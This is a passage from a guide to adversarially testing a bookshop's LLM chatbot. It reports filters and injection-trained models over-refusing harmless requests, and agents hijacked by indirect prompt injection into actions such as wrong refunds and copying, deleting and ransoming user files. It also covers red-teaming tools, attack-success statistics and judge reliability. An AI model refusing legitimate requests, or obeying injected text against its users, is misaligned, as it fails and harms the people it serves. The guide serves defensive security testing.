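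The tester can check this safely by asking the chatbot to repeat a harmless formatting tag and seeing whether the page displays the tag as text or applies it. Some chat windows format text on purpose, so bold type alone isn't a fault. The shop can say which tags it meant to allow.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. The list ranks risks against one another, so a risk can fall even if developers still make the same mistakes.

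### Limits on cost

Uncontrolled use of resources rose from tenth to sixth on the same list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an analysis by a security company, explains that the emphasis has moved from crashing a service to running up its bill. An attacker can send a message that costs little but triggers expensive processing, especially if the model reasons at length or calls several tools.

Limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent this. Some of Anthropic's models accept up to a million tokens in one request, so ten requests a minute could contain a thousand tokens in total or ten million. In the forum thread on truncation, a participant estimated that a 272,000-token request to GPT-5.2 would cost $0.48. At that price, ten a minute would cost $288 an hour. The bookshop's 2,000-character limit would keep each message short, but attached files, earlier messages and tool results could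 still make the model's input very long.

The new OWASP entry calls for token-based controls, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. The shop can test a cap cheaply by setting it to £1 on the test copy and checking that the service stops at that limit. It should also check what other customers see when it does. If the cap covers the whole shop, one person can use up the day's allowance and shut everyone else out, so the shop also needs a smaller cap for each account.

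### Harmless messages that get blocked

Strict checks also block legitimate users. A form that bans apostrophes to stop SQL injection will reject anyone called O'Brien, and the ban is unnecessary if queries are parameterised. A length limit counted in bytes allows fewer characters in some languages than in others. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, 2,000 bytes hold 2,000 unaccented English letters but only about 1,000 Greek letters or 666 common Chinese characters.

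Accented names cause another problem because Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Renée's account name may therefore fail to match the same name in the order record. SEI's *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, a rule for Java programmers, recommends converting text to a standard form before checking it.

Filters that classify input by its meaning make less predictable mistakes. Many respond to individual words, so they can flag harmless prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" used to mean stopping a computer process. The paper's own filter wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set designed to catch this mistake.

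In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five prompt-injection filters. They ran each filter on about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts, then on 113 harmless prompts containing three words common in attacks, and then on the same 113 with those words removed.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts blocked | Prompts with attack-like words blocked | Same prompts without the words |
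|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues attribute the jump between the first two columns to the attack-like words, but the last column only partly supports this. Lakera Guard still blocked 47.7% of the prompts after the words were removed, so something else about those prompts must explain most of its increase. For PromptGuard 2, removing the words eliminated nearly all the false alarms.

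Other filters do better on similar prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless text containing one, two or three attack-like words. As the number of these words increased, Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%, and Qwen3Guard's from zero to 3.5%. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms in 339 prompts, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be nearly 1%.

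A low false-alarm rate can mean that a filter catches little. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other filters rejected one and three. The paper attributes their low figures to more permissive detection rules. Llama Guard stopped more attacks than either of them.

How often a filter blocks ordinary messages matters more to the bookshop than how often it blocks harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its filter blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries from real use. If a filter blocks 4% of harmless messages at random, about 22% of harmless six-message conversations will have at least one message blocked. Real blocks aren't random, so some customers would be blocked more often than others. Filtering the documents and emails that the chatbot reads adds more mistakes. *Securing AI Agents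 Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that its defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly because the texts contained language that resembled instructions, as technical documentation often does. A bookshop that sells programming manuals can expect some mistakes of this kind.

Defences built into the model also cause false refusals. Li and colleagues gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The undefended model refused 0.5% of the first and 4% of the second. StruQ teaches a model to obey one part of a prompt and treat another as data, so the second question may have looked like an injected instruction. Similarly, if a customer asks for a refund and then adds a question about delivery, the model could refuse the delivery question.

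An outside tester can measure how often the API refuses customers' harmless prompts without knowing which layer refused them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whatever the cause. On 100 harmless prompts, the model refused 8% with no safeguards and 39% when a prompt encouraged it to be cautious. The shop can repeat the test with individual safeguards switched off to see how many false refusals each one adds.

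An average can hide a group of customers who fare much worse than the rest. To look for such a group, the tester can write a harmless refund request and change only the customer's name, the language or whether the message includes a few lines of code from a programming book. Each version needs many runs on matching orders, and a fluent speaker should check the translations. Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses 2% of requests in English and 15% in Polish. If one customer in fifty writes in Polish and the rest write in English, the overall rate of wrong refusals is only 2.3%.

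## Choosing and running adversarial tests

A message can pass every structural check and still cause the bookshop's chatbot to refund a stranger. Adversarial tests look for such messages. The tester starts by considering what an attacker would want and how they could reach the model.

### Aims and routes

The taxonomy of AI attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on generative models into four groups by the attacker's aim. The table applies these four groups to the bookshop and adds the closest entries from OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks, using the ranking that SC Media gives.

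| Aim | Example at the bookshop | NIST's name for it | Closest OWASP entries, with rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | The chatbot writes instructions for a crime | Misuse enablement | No separate entry |
| Disclosure | It reveals a customer's address or its own system prompt | Privacy compromise | Sensitive information disclosure (2), hidden context exposure (8) |
| Unauthorised tool use | It refunds an order to the wrong account | Integrity violation | Excessive agency (3) |
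| Exhaustion of resources | One message sets off hundreds of order look-ups | Availability breakdown | Unbounded consumption (6) |

Prompt injection is first on the OWASP list but isn't in the table, because it is a method that can serve any of these aims.

Excessive agency means that a model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. For the 2026 list, OWASP compared its experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the two match most clearly on excessive agency. If the bookshop can run only a few tests, it is sensible to start with the refund tool.

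How serious a system prompt leak is depends on what the prompt contains. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of requests extracted more than 60% of the prompts from some models. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover hidden instructions, to keep passwords out of them, and never to rely on them as the only control. A leak of the bookshop's instructions about tone is a minor finding, but a leaked password is serious, as is a leaked refund limit that nothing else in the service enforces.

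NIST also sorts attacks by the access they need. Some require control over the training data or the model itself, which the bookshop's customers don't have. An outside tester can attack directly through the chat or indirectly through something the chatbot reads, such as an email. The victim of an indirect attack is often the person using the chatbot.

A direct attack can take one message or several. Some jailbreaks start with harmless-looking messages and work up to the forbidden request. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing single messages and longer conversations separately, because a chatbot that follows a rule at first may stop following it by the tenth turn. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study of what published tests cover, describes indirect attacks split across several documents that take effect only when an agent reads them together. A tester who sends the bookshop one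 email at a time would miss these attacks.

Four aims and three routes (a single message, a longer conversation and a document) make twelve combinations, and each can contain many specific goals. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) warns that a test may try many inputs aimed at a few chosen outcomes and leave other harmful outcomes untested. The paper concentrates on outcomes close to the user's request, such as a mostly correct answer that changes an important fact. A tester who looks only for refunds to strangers would miss an email that makes the chatbot refund the right customer the wrong amount.

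### How garak scans a chatbot

A scanner sends attacks and checks the replies automatically. NVIDIA maintains a free one called garak. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare garak to Nmap, which sends data to a network and analyses the replies to find out what is there.

The tester first sets up a connector, which sends prompts to the target and collects its replies. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak comes with connectors for the main providers' APIs and can reach other web endpoints through a short configuration file. The bookshop's tester should connect garak to the shop's own endpoint, not the provider's.

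The tester then chooses from more than 190 probes. Each may send thousands of prompts designed to expose a particular weakness, such as prompt injection or data leakage. The scanner can also paraphrase or translate the prompts before sending them. By default, it collects five replies to each prompt.

A detector checks each reply for the failure the probe was meant to cause. Some detectors look for particular words, and others are classifiers trained to recognise, for example, toxic text. The scanner reports the number of acceptable replies out of the total, so 830/840 could mean that 168 prompts got five replies each and ten replies failed. It saves every prompt and reply, logs the failures separately and produces a summary, which it can group by the entries on the OWASP list.

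Researchers often run only some of the probes. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared six models using 35 of the probes in seven groups, with three samples per probe.

Detectors have the oracle problem described earlier. One that searches for keywords finds only the failure it was written for. Derczynski and colleagues also argue that an attack can exist only where someone knows what the application's builder intended. At the bookshop, the tester can add a detector for planted markers and check refunds in the test copy of the payment system against the agreed rules.

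The scores need careful reading. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, because different probes don't share a scale. If a chatbot passes 90% of one probe and 70% of another, the tester can't conclude that the second weakness is worse. To give the scores some context, the scanner compares the target with a set of recent models, as garak's *Calibration* explains. The comparison is a Z-score,

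*z* = (*p* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *p* is the target's pass rate, *μ* is the average pass rate of the reference models and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. Suppose the reference models average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the bookshop's chatbot passes 55%. Its Z-score is 1.5, which counts as "much better than average", but it still failed 45% of the time. It may also have beaten the reference models only because it has filters and they don't.

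*Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, recommends the scanner as a first check before release but advises having a person read the failures before treating them as findings. A full scan can take hours. Rubinlake also notes that the tool tries only a few indirect injections and that flaws in authorisation or business logic need separate tests. The bookshop's greatest risks, the stranger's email and the refund rules, fall within these gaps.

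### PyRIT, promptfoo and human testers

Security specialists call this work red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists two other widely used tools. PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is a Python toolkit for building attacks on generative AI. With promptfoo, testers describe their tests in a configuration file, and the tool can generate more attacks and grade the replies. The table compares these tools and human testers by how they work, not by measured results.

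| | Coverage | Main cost | Repeatability | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Many known weaknesses, with ready-made prompts | Hours of running time and paid model output | High for fixed probes, though replies vary | The shop's own rules and most indirect attacks |
| PyRIT | Whatever the tester builds, including long conversations | Skilled programming time, plus model output | High if the tester keeps the same script and attacking model | Attacks nobody thought to build |
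| promptfoo | The tests in the file, plus generated attacks | Writing the file, plus model output | High for listed tests, lower for newly generated ones | Faults the automatic grader doesn't recognise |
| Human testers | Fewer attempts, but they can invent attacks and learn the shop's rules | Skilled people's time | Low | Failures that appear only once in hundreds of tries |

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* argues that learning so many kinds of attack burdens testers and that AI agents should build the tests for them. That would reduce the work of using a toolkit like PyRIT, but the tester would still have to decide which outcomes would harm the shop.

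Competitions bring in far more human testers than most companies could hire. Gray Swan, which tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, opened a public contest site in September 2024, and about 15,000 people joined the site's online community. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer.

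In October 2026 Gray Swan launched a contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection against agents. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become much more robust and that attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The contest rules require a person to direct each AI agent being tested and bar anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour. The bookshop's tester should watch the chatbot's refunds as closely as contestants must watch their agents.

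An earlier public contest, LLMail-Inject, resembled the bookshop's situation more closely because its target was an email assistant. *The Devil is in the Context* counts 208,095 unique attacks in the resulting collection, though these may contain far fewer different ideas.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive tests

A fixed test set sends the same prewritten inputs to every target. In an adaptive test, the tester or an attacking program reads each reply before choosing the next input, as a real attacker would. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning papers also use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows how the defence works. A test report should therefore state whether the attacker knew how the defences worked, saw the replies, or both.

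If the bookshop sends the same fixed set of 200 inputs to its chatbot this month and next month, it can easily see which results changed. Researchers have published many such sets. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes HarmBench, which covers several categories of harmful behaviour, and JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak prompts. The paper adds attacks from online forums because formal sets don't always include the long conversations and mixed techniques that people share there.

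Published prompts also become less useful over time, because developers can train their models to refuse them. Rubinlake warns that this has happened with some well-known jailbreaks, so a chatbot that resists them may be less secure than it looks. A tester can check by writing new inputs of the same class and difficulty. If the chatbot resists 99% of the published inputs but only 80% of the new ones, it may have learned to recognise the published wording.

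*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that many earlier defences for image-recognition systems also held up against fixed attacks but failed once attackers adapted. A later study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already used adaptive tests, so an adaptive test can also be too weak. When *AutoDojo* tested ten prompt-injection defences on five models, it again found that fixed tests often overestimated them.

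It is harder to establish how much more often adaptive attacks succeed than fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed in up to 50% of cases against adaptive ones. But the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, so some of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

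The researchers used only 40 cases because adaptive tests require many attempts. He et al. also used 40 cases and allowed an attacking program about 250 attempts on each, or about 10,000 attempts for one attack method. Testing all 420 cases with one method would take about 105,000 attempts.

Adaptive results are also hard to compare, because each target gets different messages and the outcome depends on the attacker's skill and number of tries. An attack may fail only because the attacker was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, describes tests with PISmith, a program that learns to attack a particular model from its own successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, PISmith had no successes to learn from. The paper leaves these runs out because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it claims robustness only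 against fixed attacks.

NIST similarly warns that evaluations in general may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, resources or luck could find. The bookshop needs both a fixed set of tests to track changes and adaptive tests to look for weaknesses that the set doesn't cover. It can add successful adaptive attacks to the fixed set, and keeping them private makes it less likely that providers have trained on them.

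### When thousands of successes are one weakness

An attacking program that finds a working trick has little incentive to look for another. A study by He and colleagues examined what happens when developers train a model on such a program's successful attacks. Zorz (2026) publicized the study in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

The researchers ran PISmith and a similar program, RL-Hammer, against two small, openly available models. Both programs used the same 560 pairs of tasks. Each pair had an ordinary task for the model and a harmful one that the program's injected text was meant to make it carry out. The researchers kept every injection that worked and trained the models to resist those injections, either by trial and reward or by imitating correct behaviour.

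They then tested each trained model on 40 new pairs, using one fixed and two adaptive attacks that neither program had produced. The last two columns of the table show how often the most successful of the three attacks worked.

| Model | Program | Task pairs broken | Successful injections | Hijacked after reward training | Hijacked after imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
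| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith always collected more successful injections, but training on them gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The largest difference was for Qwen3-4B after reward training, with 19 tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's injections and 11 after training on the other set. The other three differences were only one or two tasks out of 40, and one favoured PISmith. A larger collection therefore doesn't guarantee a better defence, but these results are only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

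The study also looked for repetition directly. A language model described how each successful injection worked, leaving out details such as account numbers. The researchers converted each description into a list of numbers, *x*, and looked for a small set of recurring techniques, *D*, that could be combined to reproduce the descriptions. For a new attack, they chose the mixture *γ* that minimises

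½‖*x* − *Dγ*‖² + *λ*‖*γ*‖₁

The first term measures how far the mixture is from the description. The second penalises mixtures that use many techniques, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A language model then graded how fully the chosen techniques explained the attack, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

If a program keeps discovering new techniques, its collection should explain more and more attacks from other sources. RL-Hammer's score on such attacks levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising, or fell, after the first two of nine rounds. The researchers' own program, which favours new techniques, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 respectively. It used the same scoring system to recognise new techniques, which may have raised its score, and all the outside attacks belonged to one family. Still, the early plateaus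 are consistent with both older programs mostly rewording a few tricks.

Both programs used checks on differences in the text to encourage variety, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words. The number of broken tasks gives a better idea of a collection's variety than the number of injections. PISmith's 7,132 successes against Qwen3-4B came from 385 task pairs, an average of nearly 19 per pair.

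The bookshop could group successful attacks by the fix that stops them. Suppose 300 different emails each get a refund paid to the wrong account, and all of them fail once the refund tool checks who placed the order. The report should count one missing check and keep the 300 emails as evidence. Blocking a phrase that all 300 emails contain would also stop them, but the refund tool still wouldn't check who placed the order.

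### Harmless controls

A chatbot can resist every attack by refusing every request, just as it can pass tests that check whether it refuses late refunds by refusing all refunds. The tester therefore also needs harmless controls, which are ordinary requests that resemble the attacks.

He and colleagues gave their models 97 ordinary tasks with no injected text. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's injections lowered Llama-8B's worst hijacking rate to 15%, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the model completed from 39 to 15. As with StruQ, the model may have learned to refuse text that sounds like an instruction. With the researchers' own training method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 tasks instead of 60, and adaptive attacks hijacked at most 10% of the 40 test cases on the three models tested.

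In an indirect attack, the tester can check both security and usefulness in the same conversation. A customer asks for something ordinary, and the injected text asks for something else. He and colleagues' reward for a good outcome during standard reward training is

*r* = *u* × (1 − *a*)

where *u* is 1 if the customer's task gets done and *a* is 1 if the attack works. The reward is therefore 1 only if the chatbot helps the customer and ignores the attacker. For a test report, it is better to record *u* and *a* separately, because a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a stolen refund from an unanswered question.

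Controls also show whether the attack reached the model. If the bookshop's mail server puts the test emails in a spam folder, every attack will fail and the chatbot will look secure. A harmless email sent by the same route should get a normal reply. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that the search system finds a planted document before testing whether the model follows the document's instructions.

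A good control matches the attack in length, language, format and subject, and differs mainly in being authorised. For example, if the attack is an email that tries to obtain someone else's refund, the control is an email from the rightful customer asking for the same refund. If the shop accepts refund requests only through the chat window, the tester needs a different harmless email, such as a request for a receipt.

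### A test plan for the bookshop

Suppose the shop has agreed to the test and provided fictitious customers and a copy of its payment system. The tester chooses one goal for each aim and agrees with the shop on what counts as success.

| Goal | Sign of success | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Make the chatbot write forbidden content | A judge finds usable instructions for a crime | A question about the plot of a crime novel |
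| Obtain another customer's address | The planted marker appears in the reply | A customer asks for their own address |
| Get a refund for someone else's order | The payment copy records the refund | The rightful customer asks for the same refund |
| Run up the bill | The cost of the conversation exceeds an agreed limit | A customer asks about three of their own orders |

Before attacking a shop's chatbot, the tester asks it for another customer's refund without using any tricks. If the chatbot issues the refund, the service lacks a basic check, and the shop should fix that first. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise a tester can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

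A scan with a few relevant garak probes gives a quick first look. For the main test, the tester collects 20 attack inputs for each of the twelve combinations of aim and route. HarmBench and JailbreakBench can supply some of the inputs that seek forbidden content, and the LLMail-Inject collection is a natural source for the email route. No published set is designed for this shop's refund tool, so the tester has to adapt existing attacks or write new ones. The OWASP AI Exchange also suggests keeping a separate set of attacks whose success the shop would accept, in case the shop changes its mind later.

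Running each of the 240 attack inputs five times takes 1,200 conversations, and an equal number of controls brings the total to 2,400. The tester mixes attacks and controls so that a slowdown or an unannounced update affects both. Every conversation starts from the same account balances and orders.

The adaptive part allows 100 attempts for each combination, or 1,200 more conversations. If an attack works, the tester repeats it to confirm the result, then uses the remaining attempts on clearly different techniques. The whole plan requires 3,600 conversations. With an average of four messages each, that is 14,400 requests, which take four hours at one request per second if the chatbot can sustain that rate.

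The tester should write down the stopping rules before starting. The fixed part runs to the end regardless of the results, because stopping at the first success, or continuing until one appears, would distort the success rate. The adaptive part ends after its 100 attempts. The emergency stops already agreed with the shop, such as the spending cap, override both rules.

If the shop can't run 3,600 conversations, it can drop whole combinations, starting with those where a failure would do the least harm, and list them in the report as untested. Dropping the controls instead would cut the number of conversations by a third, but a chatbot that had stopped helping customers could then get a perfect score.

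## Judging whether an attack succeeded and how often

In the sample report for the bookshop, a stranger's email obtained a refund in 6 of 40 tries. The attack success rate is 15% if the tester counts attempts, but 100% if the tester counts goals, because the attack reached its only goal. Researchers publish both kinds of figure under the same name, so a test report has to specify which one it uses.

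### Attempts and goals

For *n* goals with up to *K* attempts at each, the rate per goal is

ASR = (goals with at least one success in *K* attempts) / *n*

This rate rises with *K* even if the attack stays the same. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. A thief needs only one refund, so the bookshop should care most about the rate per goal, measured at the number of emails a thief might realistically send.

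Some papers count successes in other ways. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers measuring an attack's dependability by counting a goal only if all *k* attempts succeed. The success rate then falls as *k* grows, and an attack that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts instead of goals. Its 10,389 prompts cover 2,665 harmful goals, so goals with more prompts have more influence on the result.

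The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose a tester has ten goals and 10% of all attempts succeed. If each goal has a 10% chance per attempt, a tester who makes 100 attempts at each will almost certainly reach all ten. But if attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other nine never do, the tester will reach only one goal after 100 attempts at each.

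### What repeated attempts did to real agents

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early measurement of this effect. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes indirect injections against agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five injected tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

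On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the institute made 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all have failed, so some cases must have been much harder than others. The averages also did not account for differences in harm. The attack on the user's files rarely worked, but it would have done far more damage than the harmless email.

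Later models show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a graphical interface. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

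The single-attempt figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 come from tests in different settings, so they don't show that Opus 4.6 was easier to attack. Counting the models that testers broke isn't much help either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and broke every one at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

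### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

An attacker with a script can make more attempts than most testers can pay for. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. They used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges.

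The obvious method, which puts each request's success rate in the 100 attempts into the formula above and averages the results, nearly always gave predictions that were too low. They missed the real figures by 12 percentage points on average. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a predicted chance of zero, however long the attacker continues. But if its real chance is one in 500 per attempt, the attacker has about an 86% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts.

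Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Their best method uses the rate within *n* attempts to predict the rate within a larger number, *N*:

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

*α* comes from fitting the curve to the results. A small *α* means that many requests have a close to zero chance of succeeding, so the rate climbs slowly. If an attack reaches 40% of its goals within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the formula predicts about 70% within 1,000. The team's predictions missed by an average of 1.7 points.

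The experiment also showed that an attack that works better on a single attempt may work worse over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that made random changes to the text started behind one that used a specially trained model, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. The formula assumes that earlier replies don't influence later attempts, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker who adapts to them.

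### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions drawn from them. A claim that one chatbot is safer than another is about the chance that a certain kind of attack, with a goal from a certain range, succeeds by a certain standard. The success rate on the test messages is only an estimate of that chance.

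Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying chances must be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails this condition, no matter how many patients are enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure the chance it is supposed to measure.

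One study reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. For each request, the new method collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program chose the most promising one. The established method collected only one reply per request. Over 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two success rates don't show which method is more effective.

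A fairer baseline is the plain request, sent as many times as the attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't reliable, but much of these methods' apparent success may come from repetition.

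Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got a similar result at an ordinary sampling temperature. When they sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 model once each, their main judge counted none as successful. After 100 tries at each request, it counted 25 as successful.

Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. Against the model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, and one that sets it in a fictional story succeeded on 32%. The rewriting method was allowed up to 25 replies per goal, while the story method was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the story method rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, which may account for some of its fall.

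The second condition can fail because of the test questions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from the 17-method comparison that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A harmless answer to a harmless question shouldn't count as a successful attack.

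These conditions matter less when a tester only wants to know whether a failure is possible. One refund to a stranger proves that the bookshop has a problem, however many attempts were made. The conditions matter when the shop wants to claim that a new filter halved the risk, or that one provider's model is safer than another's.

### How often judges are wrong

The payment copy, the planted marker and the bill show whether an attack succeeded for three of the bookshop's four goals. For the fourth, a person or program has to judge whether a reply contains usable instructions for a crime.

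The crudest way to judge attacks is to search the replies for phrases such as "I can't help" and count every reply without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. For attacks translated into less common languages, the phrase search gave a success rate of 96%, and the language model gave 2.7%. Vicuna had merely translated the request back into English in 31 of its 50 final replies.

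Better judges also disagree with people. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 replies that three human annotators had labelled. One was a classifier that the developers of the HarmBench test set had trained for the task. The others were small, general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The last column is calculated from Gao's counts.

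| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The annotators put the rate at 45%. The same replies could therefore support a claim that attacks usually work or that they almost never do. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the three language models, so the wording may explain some of their misses. Larger models might also do much better.

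In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automatic judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's.

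Gao found that the same classifier agreed with people 90% of the time. The gap is probably due mainly to the choice of replies. Schwinn and colleagues first ran a separate automatic judge over all the replies and asked people to label only those it called harmful. The labellers judged just 22% of these to be harmful. The sample therefore left out the plain refusals that almost any judge classifies correctly, and consisted largely of replies that one judge had already misclassified.

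Suppose a test produces 900 plain refusals and 100 difficult replies. A judge that classifies all the refusals and 55 of the difficult replies correctly is 95.5% accurate overall, but it does little better than guessing on the difficult replies. The results of both studies could come from such a judge.

The replies being judged also differed. Gao used the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate their classifier, whereas Schwinn and colleagues used replies from other models and attacks, some of which produce garbled text. The standards of harm may have differed too. Schwinn and colleagues told labellers to count a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that requires useful instructions would disagree with those labels even when it applied its own standard correctly.

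Language models can agree closely with people on other tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, GPT-5.4 judged whether items from two reviewers were similar and matched the reference label for 152 of 164 pairs. That question is narrower than whether an attack succeeded, and nobody had written the items to confuse a model.

In attack testing, the judge's errors on difficult replies matter most, because most methods count a goal as reached if the judge flags any reply. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate, given 50 harmless replies per goal, would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as reached if its mistakes were independent. Schwinn and colleagues tested one attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they accounted for false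 alarms.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found that for some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. The bookshop's tester can also read the flagged replies, since a test of 1,200 attacks is unlikely to produce too many for one person to check.

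### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

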